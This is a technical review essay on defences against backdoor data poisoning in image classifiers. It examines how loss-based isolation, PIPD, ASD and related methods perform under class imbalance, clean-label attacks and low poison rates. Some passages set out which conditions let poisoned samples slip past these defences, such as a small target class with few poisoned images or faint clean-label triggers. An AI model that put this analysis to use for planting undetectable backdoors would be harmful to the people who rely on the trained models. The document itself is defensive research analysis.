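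A trigger's strength is related to how quickly it is learned, but isn't the same thing. The strength assumption compares the trigger with features that occur in equally many images, whereas a loss ranking compares a trigger in 150 images with natural features that may occur in thousands. A trigger can be very strong for the number of images it appears in and still be learned more slowly than those features.

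Estimating strength also takes a lot of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small models for each setting, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. In one of their eight settings, with 5% of the images poisoned, the estimate barely separated poisoned from clean images (an AUC of 60.9%). Each model saw about half of the poisoned images, which was apparently enough to teach it the trigger fully, so adding another changed nothing and the measured strength was about zero. Training each model on 30% of the data raised the AUC to 99.34%. A loss ranking made too late has a similar problem, because the model has already learned the trigger.

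The argument is strongest for the hats, where every label is right. It is weaker for a frog labelled "aeroplane", because anyone who knows what frogs look like can see that the label is wrong. That knowledge is an assumption about the data, and defences that start from a few verified clean images rely on it.

### Using the isolated set as a seed

PIPD relies less on the loss ranking. Chen and colleagues treat the 1% of images with the lowest loss as a seed for the poisoned group and the 20% with the highest loss as a seed for the clean group. They then use the activity inside the network to sort the remaining images.

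Each layer of an image network has many channels, and each channel responds to some pattern in the image. The defender scores every channel by

$$d = \max_{x \in P} f(x) - (\mu_B + 3\sigma_B)$$

where f(x) is the channel's response to image x, P is the poisoned seed, and μ_B and σ_B are the mean and standard deviation of the responses to the clean seed B. A high score means that at least one image in the poisoned seed excites the channel far more than clean images normally do. The defender picks the highest-scoring channels in each layer, adds up every training image's responses in them, and splits the totals into a high group and a low group. The low group joins the clean seed, which makes the next estimate of normal responses more accurate, and the process repeats for eight rounds. The poisoned seed stays the same throughout.

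The repetition is necessary. At a 20% poison rate, the first round wrongly flagged around 30% of the clean images, and BadNets still succeeded 99.81% of the time against a model trained on that split. After three rounds, BadNets, Blend, Trojan and Dynamic all succeeded less than 2% of the time.

Using the maximum is meant to make the score tolerate clean images in the seed, since a few would distort an average but a single poisoned image is enough to set the maximum. Chen and colleagues tested this at a 5% poison rate by mixing clean images into the 500-image seed. With 80% of the seed clean, recall was at least 99.72% against all five attacks. The false positive rate was at most 0.10% for four of them. For Trojan it was 0.62%, or about 295 clean images, which puts precision at about 89%.

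This is strong evidence that a loss ranking with 20% precision can be good enough. However, the test used randomly selected clean images, whereas the ones that contaminate a real seed are the easiest in the dataset. These easy images may share features that activate particular channels. Because PIPD compares them with the hardest images in the dataset, it could pick out channels that respond to easy images instead of to the trigger.

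The seed also contained 100 poisoned images. At a 0.3% poison rate on CIFAR-10, the seed had only about 3, and PIPD caught none of the patch attack's images. In the ImageNette test in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, at the same poison rate, the seed had 43% of the poisoned images, but recall after refinement was again 0%. Because poison was rare, that seed was still about 97% clean, compared with 80% in the original test. The ImageNette ranking also came after 10 epochs instead of 200, so the network may not yet have had channels that responded clearly to the trigger.

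Cover samples cause a further problem by giving the poisoned images high losses, which puts them in the clean seed. Suppose that a channel responds with the same value to every image with the trigger and with zero to all others. If more than 10% of the clean seed has the trigger, μ_B + 3σ_B exceeds the channel's response to the trigger, and its score is negative. On CIFAR-10 the clean seed starts with 10,000 images, so just over 1,000 with the trigger would be enough to make the score negative in the first round. The score can become positive in later rounds if enough images without the trigger join the seed to bring that share below 10%. But images never leave the clean seed, so the triggered ones continue to raise μ_B + 3σ_B.

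## When classes differ in size

CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in every class, so before poisoning, no class has a lower loss just because it is common. Most real datasets are less balanced. Lin and colleagues mention medical diagnosis, where healthy samples can outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to one. In such datasets, part of a sample's loss depends only on the size of its class, and a single ranking or threshold for all classes does not separate that part from the effect of a trigger.

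### The loss that comes from class sizes alone

Early in training, a network can lower its average loss without using the images at all, by giving more probability to common labels. Suppose that it gives every image the same probabilities, q_k for class k, and that a share s_k of the training images has label k. The average loss is then

$$-\sum_k s_k \ln q_k$$

which is lowest when q_k = s_k. A model that has learned only the class frequencies therefore gives each sample in class k a loss of

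$$\ell_k = -\ln s_k$$

With ten equal classes, the starting loss is 2.3 for every sample. GTSRB, the traffic sign dataset, has 43 classes of very different sizes. Its public training set has 39,209 images. The largest class, the 50 km/h speed limit, has 2,250 of them (5.7%), and the smallest classes have 210 each (0.5%). The starting loss is 2.86 for the largest class and 5.23 for the smallest.

The gap shrinks as the network learns to recognise signs, but the order can persist. Suppose that the features in an image make it L times as likely to come from its labelled class as from the rest of the data. By Bayes' rule, the loss of a well-calibrated model is

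$$\ell = \ln\left(1 + \frac{1-s_k}{s_k L}\right)$$

| Strength of the evidence, L | Loss in the largest GTSRB class | Loss in a smallest GTSRB class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 2.86 | 5.23 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 0.018 |

In the last row both losses are close to zero, but ranking them would still put the image from the largest class first. A poisoned image with a small class's label needs evidence about 11 times as strong to reach the same loss as an image from the largest class.

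Local gradient ascent limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. It pushes losses in the large classes back up once they fall below gamma, but images in small classes may still be well above gamma when the defender ranks the samples. Any class with more than 61% of the data starts below a gamma of 0.5, before the network has learned anything about the images.

Classes of equal size can also differ in average loss, because some are harder to recognise. Chen and colleagues give these differences as one reason why Anti-Backdoor Learning may fail to isolate poisoned samples, but they don't measure how much they matter.

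### How poisoning changes the size of the target class

A dirty-label attack unbalances a balanced dataset, because every poisoned image moves into the target class. If the attacker takes the images from the other nine classes of CIFAR-10, the target class has a share of 10% + r after poisoning:

| Poison rate | Share of data with the target label | Starting loss, target class | Starting loss, other classes | Clean share of the target class |
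|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 2.21 | 2.31 | 91% |
| 10% | 20% | 1.61 | 2.42 | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.51 | 3.11 | 17% |
| 70% | 80% | 0.22 | 3.81 | 12.5% |

This head start helps the defender find the right class, but it doesn't separate poisoned images from clean ones within that class. Before the network learns the trigger or any ordinary features, all images with the target label have the same loss. A random selection from the target class would be 9% poisoned if the poison rate is 1%, and 87.5% poisoned if it is 70%.

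At 70%, the starting loss of the target class is already below gamma, so its clean images look suspicious along with the poisoned ones. These clean images are a small problem because the poisoned images outnumber them seven to one.

Poison aimed at a small class can have a higher starting loss than clean images in a large class. Suppose an attacker takes images from across GTSRB and gives them the label of a class with 210 images. At a 1% poison rate, the class grows to 602 images and its starting loss is 4.18, compared with 2.87 for the largest class. The target class doesn't reach the size of the largest one until the poison rate is about 4.9%. At 10%, it has 4,131 images and a starting loss of 2.25, the lowest in the dataset.

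So a small target class protects poisoned samples from a loss ranking only when there are few of them. The network also learns a trigger later when it is rare, and the two effects would add up. An attacker could more easily avoid the isolated set by combining a small target class with a low poison rate, provided the backdoor still worked.

### Measurements on unbalanced data

The BadNets test on GTSRB by Li and colleagues is the oldest relevant evidence. Precision was 89% even without local gradient ascent, which suggests that unequal classes need not spoil the ranking. But the test was favourable because the poison targeted label 1, which in the dataset's own numbering is the 30 km/h speed limit, the second-largest class with 2,220 images. With 10% poison, that class would hold about 16% of the data, three times as much as any other. The result is therefore weak evidence about poison aimed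 at a class of 210 images.

More recently, Lin and colleagues tested much greater imbalance. They kept one CIFAR-10 class large, shrank the other nine, and ran several defences against ten attacks on a PreActResNet18 classifier. Their dirty-label attacker relabels images from the small classes as the large one. The table gives the recall and false positive rate of Anti-Backdoor Learning for seven of the attacks.

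| Attack | Large class 2 times the size of the others | Large class 100 times the size of the others |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 23.6% / 2.6% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Blend | 36.2% / 8.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Trojan | 15.2% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| WaNet | 60.3% / 11.5% | 10.2% / 1.6% |
| SIG | 10.9% / 3.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| AdapBlend | 10.3% / 4.7% | 0.0% / 1.8% |
| Narcissus | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 1.6% |

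Recall at the 100-to-1 ratio was also zero for the three attacks not shown, so WaNet was the only one of the ten attacks for which the isolated set contained any poisoned samples.

The class-frequency calculation may explain this. If the large class kept its 5,000 images and the other nine had 50 each, the large class would hold 92% of the data. A model that knew only the class frequencies would give every image labeled as the large class a loss of 0.09. Poisoned images with that label would have the same low loss as the 5,000 clean ones. An attacker who took images only from the small classes could poison at most 450.

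The model would also learn the trigger slowly. The push on the score for the labelled class would start at about 0.08 here, compared with 0.9 in a balanced ten-class dataset. The model already predicts the large class for almost everything, so detecting the trigger would reduce the loss very little. The trigger would become useful only later, for telling poisoned frogs from the few frogs that kept their label. This account is an inference from the loss function, and Lin and colleagues don't test it. They give a more general explanation, that statistics and thresholds computed over the whole dataset mostly reflect the large class.

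The zero recalls are weaker evidence than they seem because so few images were isolated. At zero recall, every isolated image is clean, so the isolated set's share of the data can't exceed the false positive rate. For BadNets that rate is 0.2%, or about 10 images. In a separate test on the same kind of data, BadNets succeeded every time at a 0.3% poison rate, which would be only 16 images. If the main comparison used a similar number, 10 images chosen at random would miss all 16 about 97% of the time. The ranking found nothing useful, but we can't tell from these results whether it was inverted. For Trojan and SIG, the isolated sets had at most two or three images, whereas the default 1% would have been about 54, so the comparison didn't use the default cut-off. That choice may explain some of the lost recall.

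The suitable threshold for RPP, Lin and colleagues' own detector, can vary widely with class balance. RPP adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change, on the theory that a trigger keeps the prediction stable. The defender flags images whose predictions change less than those of almost all of 100 known-clean images. The resulting threshold was about 0.5 on balanced data and about 0.001 when the large class was 200 times the size of the others, so a threshold fixed on balanced data would have been useless on the unbalanced set.

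RPP found all the BadNets poisoned samples at the 100-to-1 ratio, with a false positive rate of 9.2%. Even if the attacker had poisoned all 450 images in the small classes, about half of the images RPP flagged would have been clean.

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, trained ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 50 times the size of its smallest, and compared attacks that targeted the largest, middle and smallest classes. WaNet, a dirty-label attack, succeeded 95.05% of the time with large target classes and 96.59% with small ones. They suggest that the link between trigger and label is easier to learn when poisoned images dominate the target class.

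Success fell from 86.67% to 33.71% for CL and from 90.81% to 41.43% for SIG. Both are clean-label attacks, and a small class has few images for them to poison. In their 2021 GTSRB experiments, Li and colleagues list a 10% poison rate for SIG, but no GTSRB class has more than 5.7% of the images. A clean-label attack can't reach 10% there, so either the percentage isn't a share of all the images or the attack differed from its description.

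None of these experiments measures how the precision of a loss ranking depends on the size of the target class. Li and colleagues used one target class on GTSRB, Lin and colleagues aimed their dirty-label poison at the largest class, and Pang and colleagues varied the target but did not rank samples by loss. A direct test would be to aim the same number of poisoned images at a large class and then at a small one, isolate the same share of the data each time, and report precision, recall and the labels in the isolated set.

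### Ranking within each class

One remedy is to rank the images in each class separately and isolate the same share of every class. Each poisoned image is then compared only with images that have the same label, so the class-frequency term cancels out. Poisoned images labeled as a GTSRB class of 210 images would no longer need a lower loss than the easiest of 2,250 speed-limit signs to be isolated.

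The price is that the defender must isolate images from every class, including those that nobody attacked. If the attacker has one target class, at most a share s_t of the isolated set can be poisoned, where s_t is the target class's share of the data:

$$\text{precision} \le s_t$$

On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate, isolating 1% of each class takes 100 images from the target class and 400 from the other nine combined. Precision can't exceed 20% and recall can't exceed 2%, even if the ranking within the target class is perfect. Isolating the same number of images from a single ranking of the whole dataset could reach 100% precision and 10% recall. To isolate all 5,000 poisoned images, the defender would have to take half of every class, including 20,000 clean images. On GTSRB, with 1% poison aimed at one of the smallest classes, isolating 1% of each class would catch at most 6 of the 392 poisoned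 images, and precision would be about 1.5%.

Unlearning would also suffer. In the CIFAR-10 example, poisoned samples would make up 20% of the isolated average and 9.9% of the average over the remaining data, so the net push to forget the trigger would be 0.10 instead of 0.91. The 400 clean images in the isolated set would also push the network away from their correct labels.

The isolated set could still serve as a seed for a second method such as PIPD. PIPD worked with the same mixture of 100 poisoned and 400 clean images, but its clean images were chosen at random, while those in the isolated set are the easiest in each class.

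The defender could also keep one ranking but subtract each class's starting loss, ranking images by ℓ + ln s_k. This resembles logit adjustment, a training method Pang and colleagues use that builds class frequencies into the loss to handle unbalanced data. The correction should help against rare poison in a small class. Against common poison it would remove part of the signal, because poisoning is what made the target class large. At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10, the poisoned images' starting loss is 0.81 lower than that of the other classes, and the correction would remove this difference. Li, Lin and Pang and their colleagues do not test such a ranking.

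ASD, the defence that starts from ten known-clean images per class, uses both kinds of ranking, but to choose clean images. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues train with labels on a "clean pool" and without labels on everything else. Every five epochs for the first 60 epochs, they add the ten images with the lowest loss in each class to the pool. They take equal numbers from each class because a small, unbalanced pool can make training collapse.

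From epoch 60 to epoch 90, the pool takes the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class. Gao and colleagues made this switch to keep poison from the target class out of the pool. At the 20% poison rate in one of their tests, the target class of CIFAR-10 would have 15,000 images, of which only 5,000 are clean, so taking half of each class would put at least 2,500 poisoned images in the pool. At any poison rate above 10%, taking half of each class would let in some poison, however well the loss ranked the images.

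Both selection rules have weaknesses on unbalanced data. Selecting equal numbers per class would bring the pool to about 120 images per class by epoch 60, which is more than half of a 210-image GTSRB class but only 5% of the largest. Ranking the whole dataset would tend to favour large classes and leave images from small ones in the unlabelled part. ASD's overall accuracy on GTSRB was close to that of an undefended model, but complete failure on a class with 0.5% of the test images would lower overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

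## When poisoned samples keep their correct labels

A clean-label attack leaves the class sizes unchanged because each poisoned image keeps its original class. The poisoned aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 therefore start with the same loss as every other image, whereas dirty-label poison enlarges the target class, which lowers that class's loss early in training. The loss of the poisoned aeroplanes then depends on how well the network can classify them without the trigger.

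### How the image content affects the loss

Suppose the network has two pieces of evidence for the label "aeroplane": c from the content of the image and t from the trigger. Both are in log-odds, so a total of zero means that "aeroplane" is as likely as the other nine classes combined. The loss is

$$\ell = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(c+t)}\right)$$

The values of c in the table are invented. The last column, one minus the probability of the label, measures how strongly an image pushes the network to learn the trigger.

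| Training image labelled "aeroplane" | c | Loss before the trigger is learned (t = 0) | Loss at t = 3 | Loss at t = 6 | Push at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean aeroplane | 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | none |
| Aeroplane with a trigger | 2 | 0.13 | 0.007 | 0.0003 | 0.12 |
| Distorted aeroplane with a trigger | −1 | 1.31 | 0.13 | 0.007 | 0.73 |
| Frog with a trigger | −4 | 4.02 | 1.31 | 0.13 | 0.98 |

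An aeroplane image that is changed only by adding a trigger starts with the same loss as the clean aeroplanes. Even a small effect from the trigger is enough to bring its loss below theirs, but training puts little pressure on the network to learn the trigger, because the image's content already predicts the label. If the attacker also distorts the aeroplane until it is hard to recognise, its loss starts higher, and the network has to use the trigger to reduce it.

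The order also depends on timing. In the first few updates the network can't recognise aeroplanes, so every image has a push of about 0.9, which on a poisoned image applies equally to the trigger and the content. If many images are poisoned, the network may learn the trigger during these updates. If only a few are, it learns what aeroplanes look like first, and the push to learn the trigger shrinks.

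SIG adds sinusoidal stripes, which leave the aeroplane recognisable. CL is closer to the third row because it adds adversarial noise, small pixel changes chosen to mislead a classifier. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same competition between the trigger and the ordinary features of the class, and lists CL among the attacks that weaken those features to make the network rely on the trigger.

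The 2021 loss curves fit this account. CL's average loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs, while SIG's fell more slowly. FC, which Li and colleagues also cite as clean-label, was another of the three slow attacks. But these averages come from a single small network, and the attacks differ in other ways besides how much they distort the content.

### None of 500, then all 500

Wu and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning on CIFAR-10 against the label-consistent attack (CL). The defence isolated 500 images each time. None of them were poisoned when the poison rate was 5%, but all of them were at 10%.

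At a 5% poison rate, 500 images chosen at random would include about 25 poisoned ones. The chance of drawing none is about one in 100 billion, so bad luck does not explain why the isolated set contained none. The ranking put clean images ahead of poisoned ones at that cut-off, so isolating slightly more images might have added only more clean ones. Unlearning then had no triggered images to use, and Wu and colleagues report that it could not remove the backdoor.

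The 100% is weaker evidence of trigger detection than it appears. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 aeroplanes, so if the poison rate is a share of the whole dataset, 10% means the attacker altered every one of them. Any aeroplane in the isolated set then counts as a correct detection, even if its loss is low only because it has a plain blue sky. A ranking unaffected by the trigger would also have scored 100% if aeroplanes had the lowest losses.

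The same ranking would have scored about 50% at the 5% rate, where half the aeroplanes were poisoned. The actual score was zero, so either the isolated set contained almost no aeroplanes or the clean aeroplanes ranked ahead of the poisoned ones. The second explanation fits an attack that makes the poisoned images hard to classify.

Precision can jump like this because isolation takes only the samples with the lowest losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 500 lowest-loss clean images have losses of around 0.01. If the poisoned images have losses of around 0.02, precision is zero. If a higher poison rate brings them down to 0.005, precision is 100%, although the losses have barely changed. Averaging the two tests to get 50% precision would describe neither of them, and the two results don't show at what poison rate between 5% and 10% precision changes, or how sharply.

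This makes it risky to check the defence by planting a test attack. A defender who poisoned every aeroplane and measured 100% precision would learn nothing about how the defence performs against an attacker who poisoned half of them. The isolated set is also the same size in both cases, and its labels are correct whether or not it contains poison.

Wu and colleagues also found that varying a main setting of Anti-Backdoor Learning had little effect on clean accuracy or attack success. They ran that test on BadNets and Blend at a 5% poison rate, so it doesn't show that the defence is equally stable against clean-label attacks.

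### Counting the poisoned images

A clean-label attacker can poison only as many images as the target class contains, so the poisoned share of the whole dataset is at most 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 equal classes. A "10%" clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 could mean 5,000 poisoned images (10% of the dataset) or 500 (10% of the class). The table gives the most likely count for each study.

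| Study | Attack | Stated poison rate | Poisoned images in CIFAR-10 | Share of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | CL | 5% and 10% | 2,500 and 5,000 | 50% and 100% |
| Chen and colleagues | SIG, CL | 8% | 2,500 | 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | frequency pattern | 5% and 0.3% | 2,500 and 150 | 50% and 3% |
| Li and colleagues | SIG, CL | 10% and 1% | probably 500 and 50 | 10% and 1% |
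| Yang and colleagues | checkerboard | 0.04% | 20 | 0.4% |

Wu and colleagues say that their code uses the poison rate to choose samples from the whole dataset. The alternative reading is also hard to believe, because it would mean that the ranking found none of the poisoned images when there were 250 and all of them, with no false positives, when there were 500.

In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo and colleagues define the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set, and their results are consistent with that definition. They isolated 2,500 images. If the frequency attack had poisoned only 5% of one class, or 250 images, at least 2,250 of the isolated images would have been clean, giving a false positive rate of about 5%, but they report 1%.

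Chen and colleagues also define the rate as a share of all the data. They list 8% for SIG and CL, but their DBD recall for SIG pointed to 5%, and so do the sizes of the isolated sets. If 2,500 images were poisoned, Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated about 2,498 images for SIG and 2,997 for CL. These are almost exactly 5% and 6% of the dataset, like the isolated sets for Blend and Dynamic. With 4,000 poisoned images, the sets would be 7.7% and 8.7%, which are unlikely settings. An 8% rate would also be impossible on their 30-class ImageNet subset, where the average class has 3.3% of the images.

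The 2021 figures are the hardest to settle. Li and colleagues say they poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, which for SIG and CL would be every aeroplane. But they list the same 10% for SIG on GTSRB, where no class is that large. Clean accuracy is also evidence against the 10% figure. After the defence, the network attacked with CL had a clean accuracy of 89.03%, compared with 89.12% for the same network trained on clean data. If every training aeroplane had been altered, the network would never have trained on an ordinary one, and failing on every aeroplane in the test set would have lowered its accuracy by about nine points.

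So the 10% was probably a share of the target class. However, SIG succeeded 62.13% of the time at the 1% rate, which is some evidence against this reading because that would be a high success rate for 50 images. A similar sinusoidal attack by Alex and colleagues succeeded only 18.90% of the time with at least 500 poisoned images, although their network and training differed. It is also possible that the network learned ordinary aeroplane features from the altered images, since noise and stripes leave much of the shape visible.

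### Why other tests at 5% look better

With the counts settled, four tests turn out to have poisoned the same number of CIFAR-10 images, and they disagree completely.

| Attack and study | Poisoned images | Isolated images | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL, Wu and colleagues | 2,500 | 500 | 0% | 0% |
| CL, Chen and colleagues | 2,500 | about 3,000 | 92.52% | 77% |
| SIG, Chen and colleagues | 2,500 | about 2,500 | 90.60% | 91% |
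| Frequency pattern, Guo and colleagues | 2,500 | 2,500 | 93% | 93% |

The last three results are better evidence than the 100% at a 10% poison rate, because half the aeroplanes in them were clean. A ranking that only favoured aeroplanes would have had about 50% precision, so these rankings separated poisoned aeroplanes from clean ones.

The two CL results may not contradict each other. The isolated set in the test by Chen and colleagues contained about 684 clean images. If these were the easiest images in the dataset, they could have filled the 500 lowest-loss places, with the 2,313 poisoned images just above them. Isolating 1% of the dataset would then have caught no poisoned images, while isolating 6% would have caught almost all of them. This is only a possibility, because the published rates don't show the order inside the set.

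The same explanation can't apply to the other two attacks. The isolated set for SIG contained only about 233 clean images, so at least 267 of the 500 lowest-loss images must have been poisoned. For the frequency attack, at least about 325 must have been poisoned.

The two implementations of CL may also differ. Wu and colleagues found that attack success falls sharply when the trigger is below a fifth of full strength. A fainter trigger would also be slower to learn, which could leave the poisoned samples with higher losses when they are ranked. The networks were similar (PreAct-ResNet18 and ResNet-18), so the architecture is a less likely cause than the trigger, the training schedule or the size of the isolated set.

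The set was a good starting point for PIPD, whatever the order inside it. Chen and colleagues report that their refinement reached 100% recall and a 0% false positive rate for both SIG and CL.

Unlearning a set of isolated clean-label images lowers clean accuracy even when every image in the set is poisoned. The images are real aeroplanes with the label "aeroplane", so raising their loss weakens the network's association between aeroplane features and that label, as well as the association between the trigger and the label. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced the success rate of CL from 100% to 1.32%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.84% to 87.60%. Against SIG, clean accuracy fell only about two points with nearly as many poisoned images isolated, so the extra false positives or the noise in the CL images must also contribute to the drop.

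### What the 2021 results for SIG and CL can tell us

In the original CIFAR-10 tests, SIG and CL were among the attacks that the defence removed most completely.

| Attack and stated poison rate | Attack success, no defence | After Anti-Backdoor Learning | Clean accuracy after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, 10% | 99.46% | 0.09% | 88.27% |
| SIG, 1% | 62.13% | 0.01% | 88.78% |
| CL, 10% | 99.83% | 0% | 89.03% |
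| CL, 1% | 54.39% | 0% | 88.54% |

These success rates are lower than a clean network would give, because a clean network with 89% accuracy would mislabel roughly 1% of other images as aeroplanes. A rate of zero means that the network had learned to avoid the label "aeroplane" whenever the trigger was present, so the isolated set almost certainly contained some triggered images. If it had contained only clean aeroplanes, the network would have become less likely to recognise any aeroplane, and clean accuracy would have fallen.

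An isolated set can contain some triggered images and still be mostly clean, however. If the 1% rate meant 50 poisoned images, the precision of a 500-image set could not have exceeded 10%. Li and colleagues report that, at the 10% rate, their isolated sets were more precise than those of two other detectors, activation clustering and spectral signatures, on all six attacks they compared, including SIG and CL. Those two detectors look for unusual patterns in the network's internal representations, and both did poorly on the clean-label attacks.

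The comparison with the undefended network also slightly favours the defence. Li and colleagues trained the undefended models without random crops, flips or blanked-out patches because these weaken backdoors, but used all three for the 60 middle epochs of the defence. These augmentations alone may have weakened an attack that succeeds only 54% or 62% of the time.

### Clean-label attacks with very few images

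The frequency attack gives the clearest test of a low poison rate. Its trigger is a faint high-frequency pattern. To poison 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attacker adds the pattern to 150 of the 5,000 target-class images.

| Dataset and poison rate | Attack success, no defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning, recall / false positive rate | PIPD | ESTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 99% | 93% / 1% | 91% / 0% | 100% / 1% |
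| CIFAR-10, 0.3% | 70% | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 100% / 1% |
| ImageNette, 5% | 95% | 99% / 1% | 99% / 0% | 100% / 1% |
| ImageNette, 0.3% | 93% | 0% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 100% / 1% |

A recall of 1% on CIFAR-10 means that the isolated set contained one or two of the 150 poisoned images, fewer than expected by chance. On ImageNette, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with fewer than 30 poisoned images. A random 5% of the data would miss all of them about a quarter of the time, so the zero recall there shows only that the ranking didn't help, not that it did worse than chance.

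The fall from 93% to 1% on CIFAR-10 is almost the same as the fall from 95% to 2% for the dirty-label patch attack in the same paper. In these tests, the number of poisoned images mattered much more than whether their labels were correct. This is somewhat reassuring about clean-label attacks at high poison rates, but not at low ones.

ESTI, which ranks the data with a model pretrained on a few clean images, found every poisoned image in all four tests. So the low-rate poison was distinguishable from clean images, and Anti-Backdoor Learning failed because of how and when it ranked the images. A 1% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 still means about 500 clean images are flagged, so ESTI's precision is roughly a quarter when only 150 images are poisoned.

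Some alternatives to loss ranking fail when poisoned samples keep their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues' label check had 0% recall against the frequency attack at poison rates of both 5% and 0.3%, as expected, because a poisoned aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane. Their distance check found 91% of the poisoned samples at the 5% rate and 97% at 0.3%, and it accounts for nearly all of the combined defence's 93% recall at both rates.

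DBD, which first trains without labels, gave erratic results. On CIFAR-10, its recall was 30% at a 5% poison rate and 64% at 0.3%, compared with about 50% by chance. The pattern reversed on ImageNette, where recall was 68% at the higher rate and 11% at the lower. Poisoned images with correct labels apparently have unusually high losses in some runs and unusually low losses in others. Guo and colleagues argue that training without labels can strengthen a clean-label backdoor, because the trigger always appears alongside the features of its class and the network learns it as one of them.

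Loss ranking has mostly done poorly against Narcissus, which uses an optimised trigger. Anti-Backdoor Learning caught 3 of 250 poisoned images in the 2022 test and none in the tests by Lin and colleagues on unbalanced data. When Alex and colleagues used Narcissus alone, deleting the lowest-loss images didn't weaken the attack, so most of its 25 poisoned images probably had losses above the cut-off.

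Alex and colleagues also plotted the average loss for each of their seven attacks over 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. All seven curves differed from the clean average, some falling faster and some more slowly, so they built BaDLoss to flag unusual curves in either direction. The sinusoidal attack was the hardest for BaDLoss to remove, and deleting low-loss images didn't stop it either. Many striped images may have had loss curves close to those of ordinary images in their class, which would explain both failures. The second row of the first table suggests this can happen when a trigger is weakly learned.

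Their Narcissus result needs some caution. They describe the sinusoidal attack as the only one of the seven that keeps the correct labels, but Yang and colleagues classify Narcissus as clean-label, as do Lin and colleagues. Either the description is a mistake or their version of Narcissus differed from the usual one.

More recent attacks need even fewer images. Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel by at most 10 of its 255 brightness levels, and the attack succeeded 95.72% of the time. They tested 19 defences and found that none consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy on normal inputs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they needed 520 images for a success rate above 83%. That is 0.4% of the dataset but about 40% of the target class.

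In the 20-image attack, an isolated set of 500 images could be at most 4% poisoned, even with a perfect ranking. A random set of 500 would usually contain no poisoned images. By the end of epoch 20, the network would have trained on poisoned images 400 times, compared with 50,000 times in a dirty-label attack at a 5% poison rate. Each poisoned image would also already be recognisable as a member of its class.

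## How much accuracy false positives cost

When an attacker poisons only 20 images, at least 480 of the 500 images that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates must be clean. How much these false positives lower accuracy depends on what the defender does with the isolated images. Unlearning them trains the network away from correct answers on the clean ones. Deleting them and retraining only leaves the network with fewer training examples. A defender can also keep the images without their labels for *semi-supervised learning*, which trains a network on labelled and unlabelled images together.

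Unlearning can do the most damage because it gets stronger as it goes on. Ordinary training pushes the network towards an image's label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label, so the push fades as the network learns the image. Unlearning reverses the push, so its strength grows from 0.01 when p is 99% to 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.99 when p is 1%. The loss also has no upper limit at which unlearning would stop.

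### Running the defence on clean data

On a clean dataset, every isolated image is a false positive. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates a fixed 1% of the data, so its false positive rate there is 1%. Li and colleagues ran it on three clean datasets in 2021, alongside three defences that repair an already trained model.

| Dataset | Isolated images | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, Anti-Backdoor Learning | Points lost | Accuracy, best of the three repair defences |
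|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 89.12% | 88.41% | 0.71 | 88.18% |
| GTSRB | 392 | 97.87% | 96.41% | 1.46 | 95.49% |
| ImageNet subset | 124 | 89.93% | 88.31% | 1.62 | 88.18% |

The drops in accuracy are small, and smaller than those of the rival methods. On GTSRB, though, the error rate rose from 2.13% to 3.59%, which means about two-thirds more misread signs. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, so these runs don't support Li and colleagues' suggestion that the method could be useful even on clean data by keeping the network from overfitting very easy samples.

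One reason for the low cost may be that most of the unlearning cancels out. Suppose the network treats all images of a class alike. The remaining data push it towards the correct label for class k, the isolated set pushes it away, and the net push is

$$\text{net}_k = \frac{n_k - m_k}{N - M} - \frac{m_k}{M}$$

where n_k of the N training images and m_k of the M isolated images belong to class k. If the 500 isolated CIFAR-10 images include 50 from each class, the two terms are both 10% and the net push is zero. If all 500 are aeroplanes, the net push is 9% − 100% = −91%, and the network could forget what aeroplanes look like. So a 1% false positive rate could cost almost nothing or nearly a tenth of the test set, depending on which classes the isolated images come from. Li and colleagues don't report their labels.

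The calculation also assumes that every image has an equal effect on the model during unlearning. Isolated images have the lowest losses in the dataset, so the gradients that move the model away from their labels start close to zero. With 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, unlearning may end before those gradients have grown much.

### Whether the 2021 comparison is fair

Li and colleagues augmented the training images for the defence but not for the undefended models that they attacked. They don't say whether they augmented the images for the undefended model trained on clean data.

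The accuracies suggest that the clean model did have augmentation. Across the six classic attacks, the undefended models averaged 83.9% at a 10% poison rate and 83.7% at 1%, so cutting the poison tenfold did not raise accuracy. Yet the clean model reached 89.12%. The undefended model for the SIG attack at 1% scored 84.01%, about five points lower, and that attack seems unlikely to explain the gap because it adds stripes to at most 500 of the 50,000 images and changes no labels.

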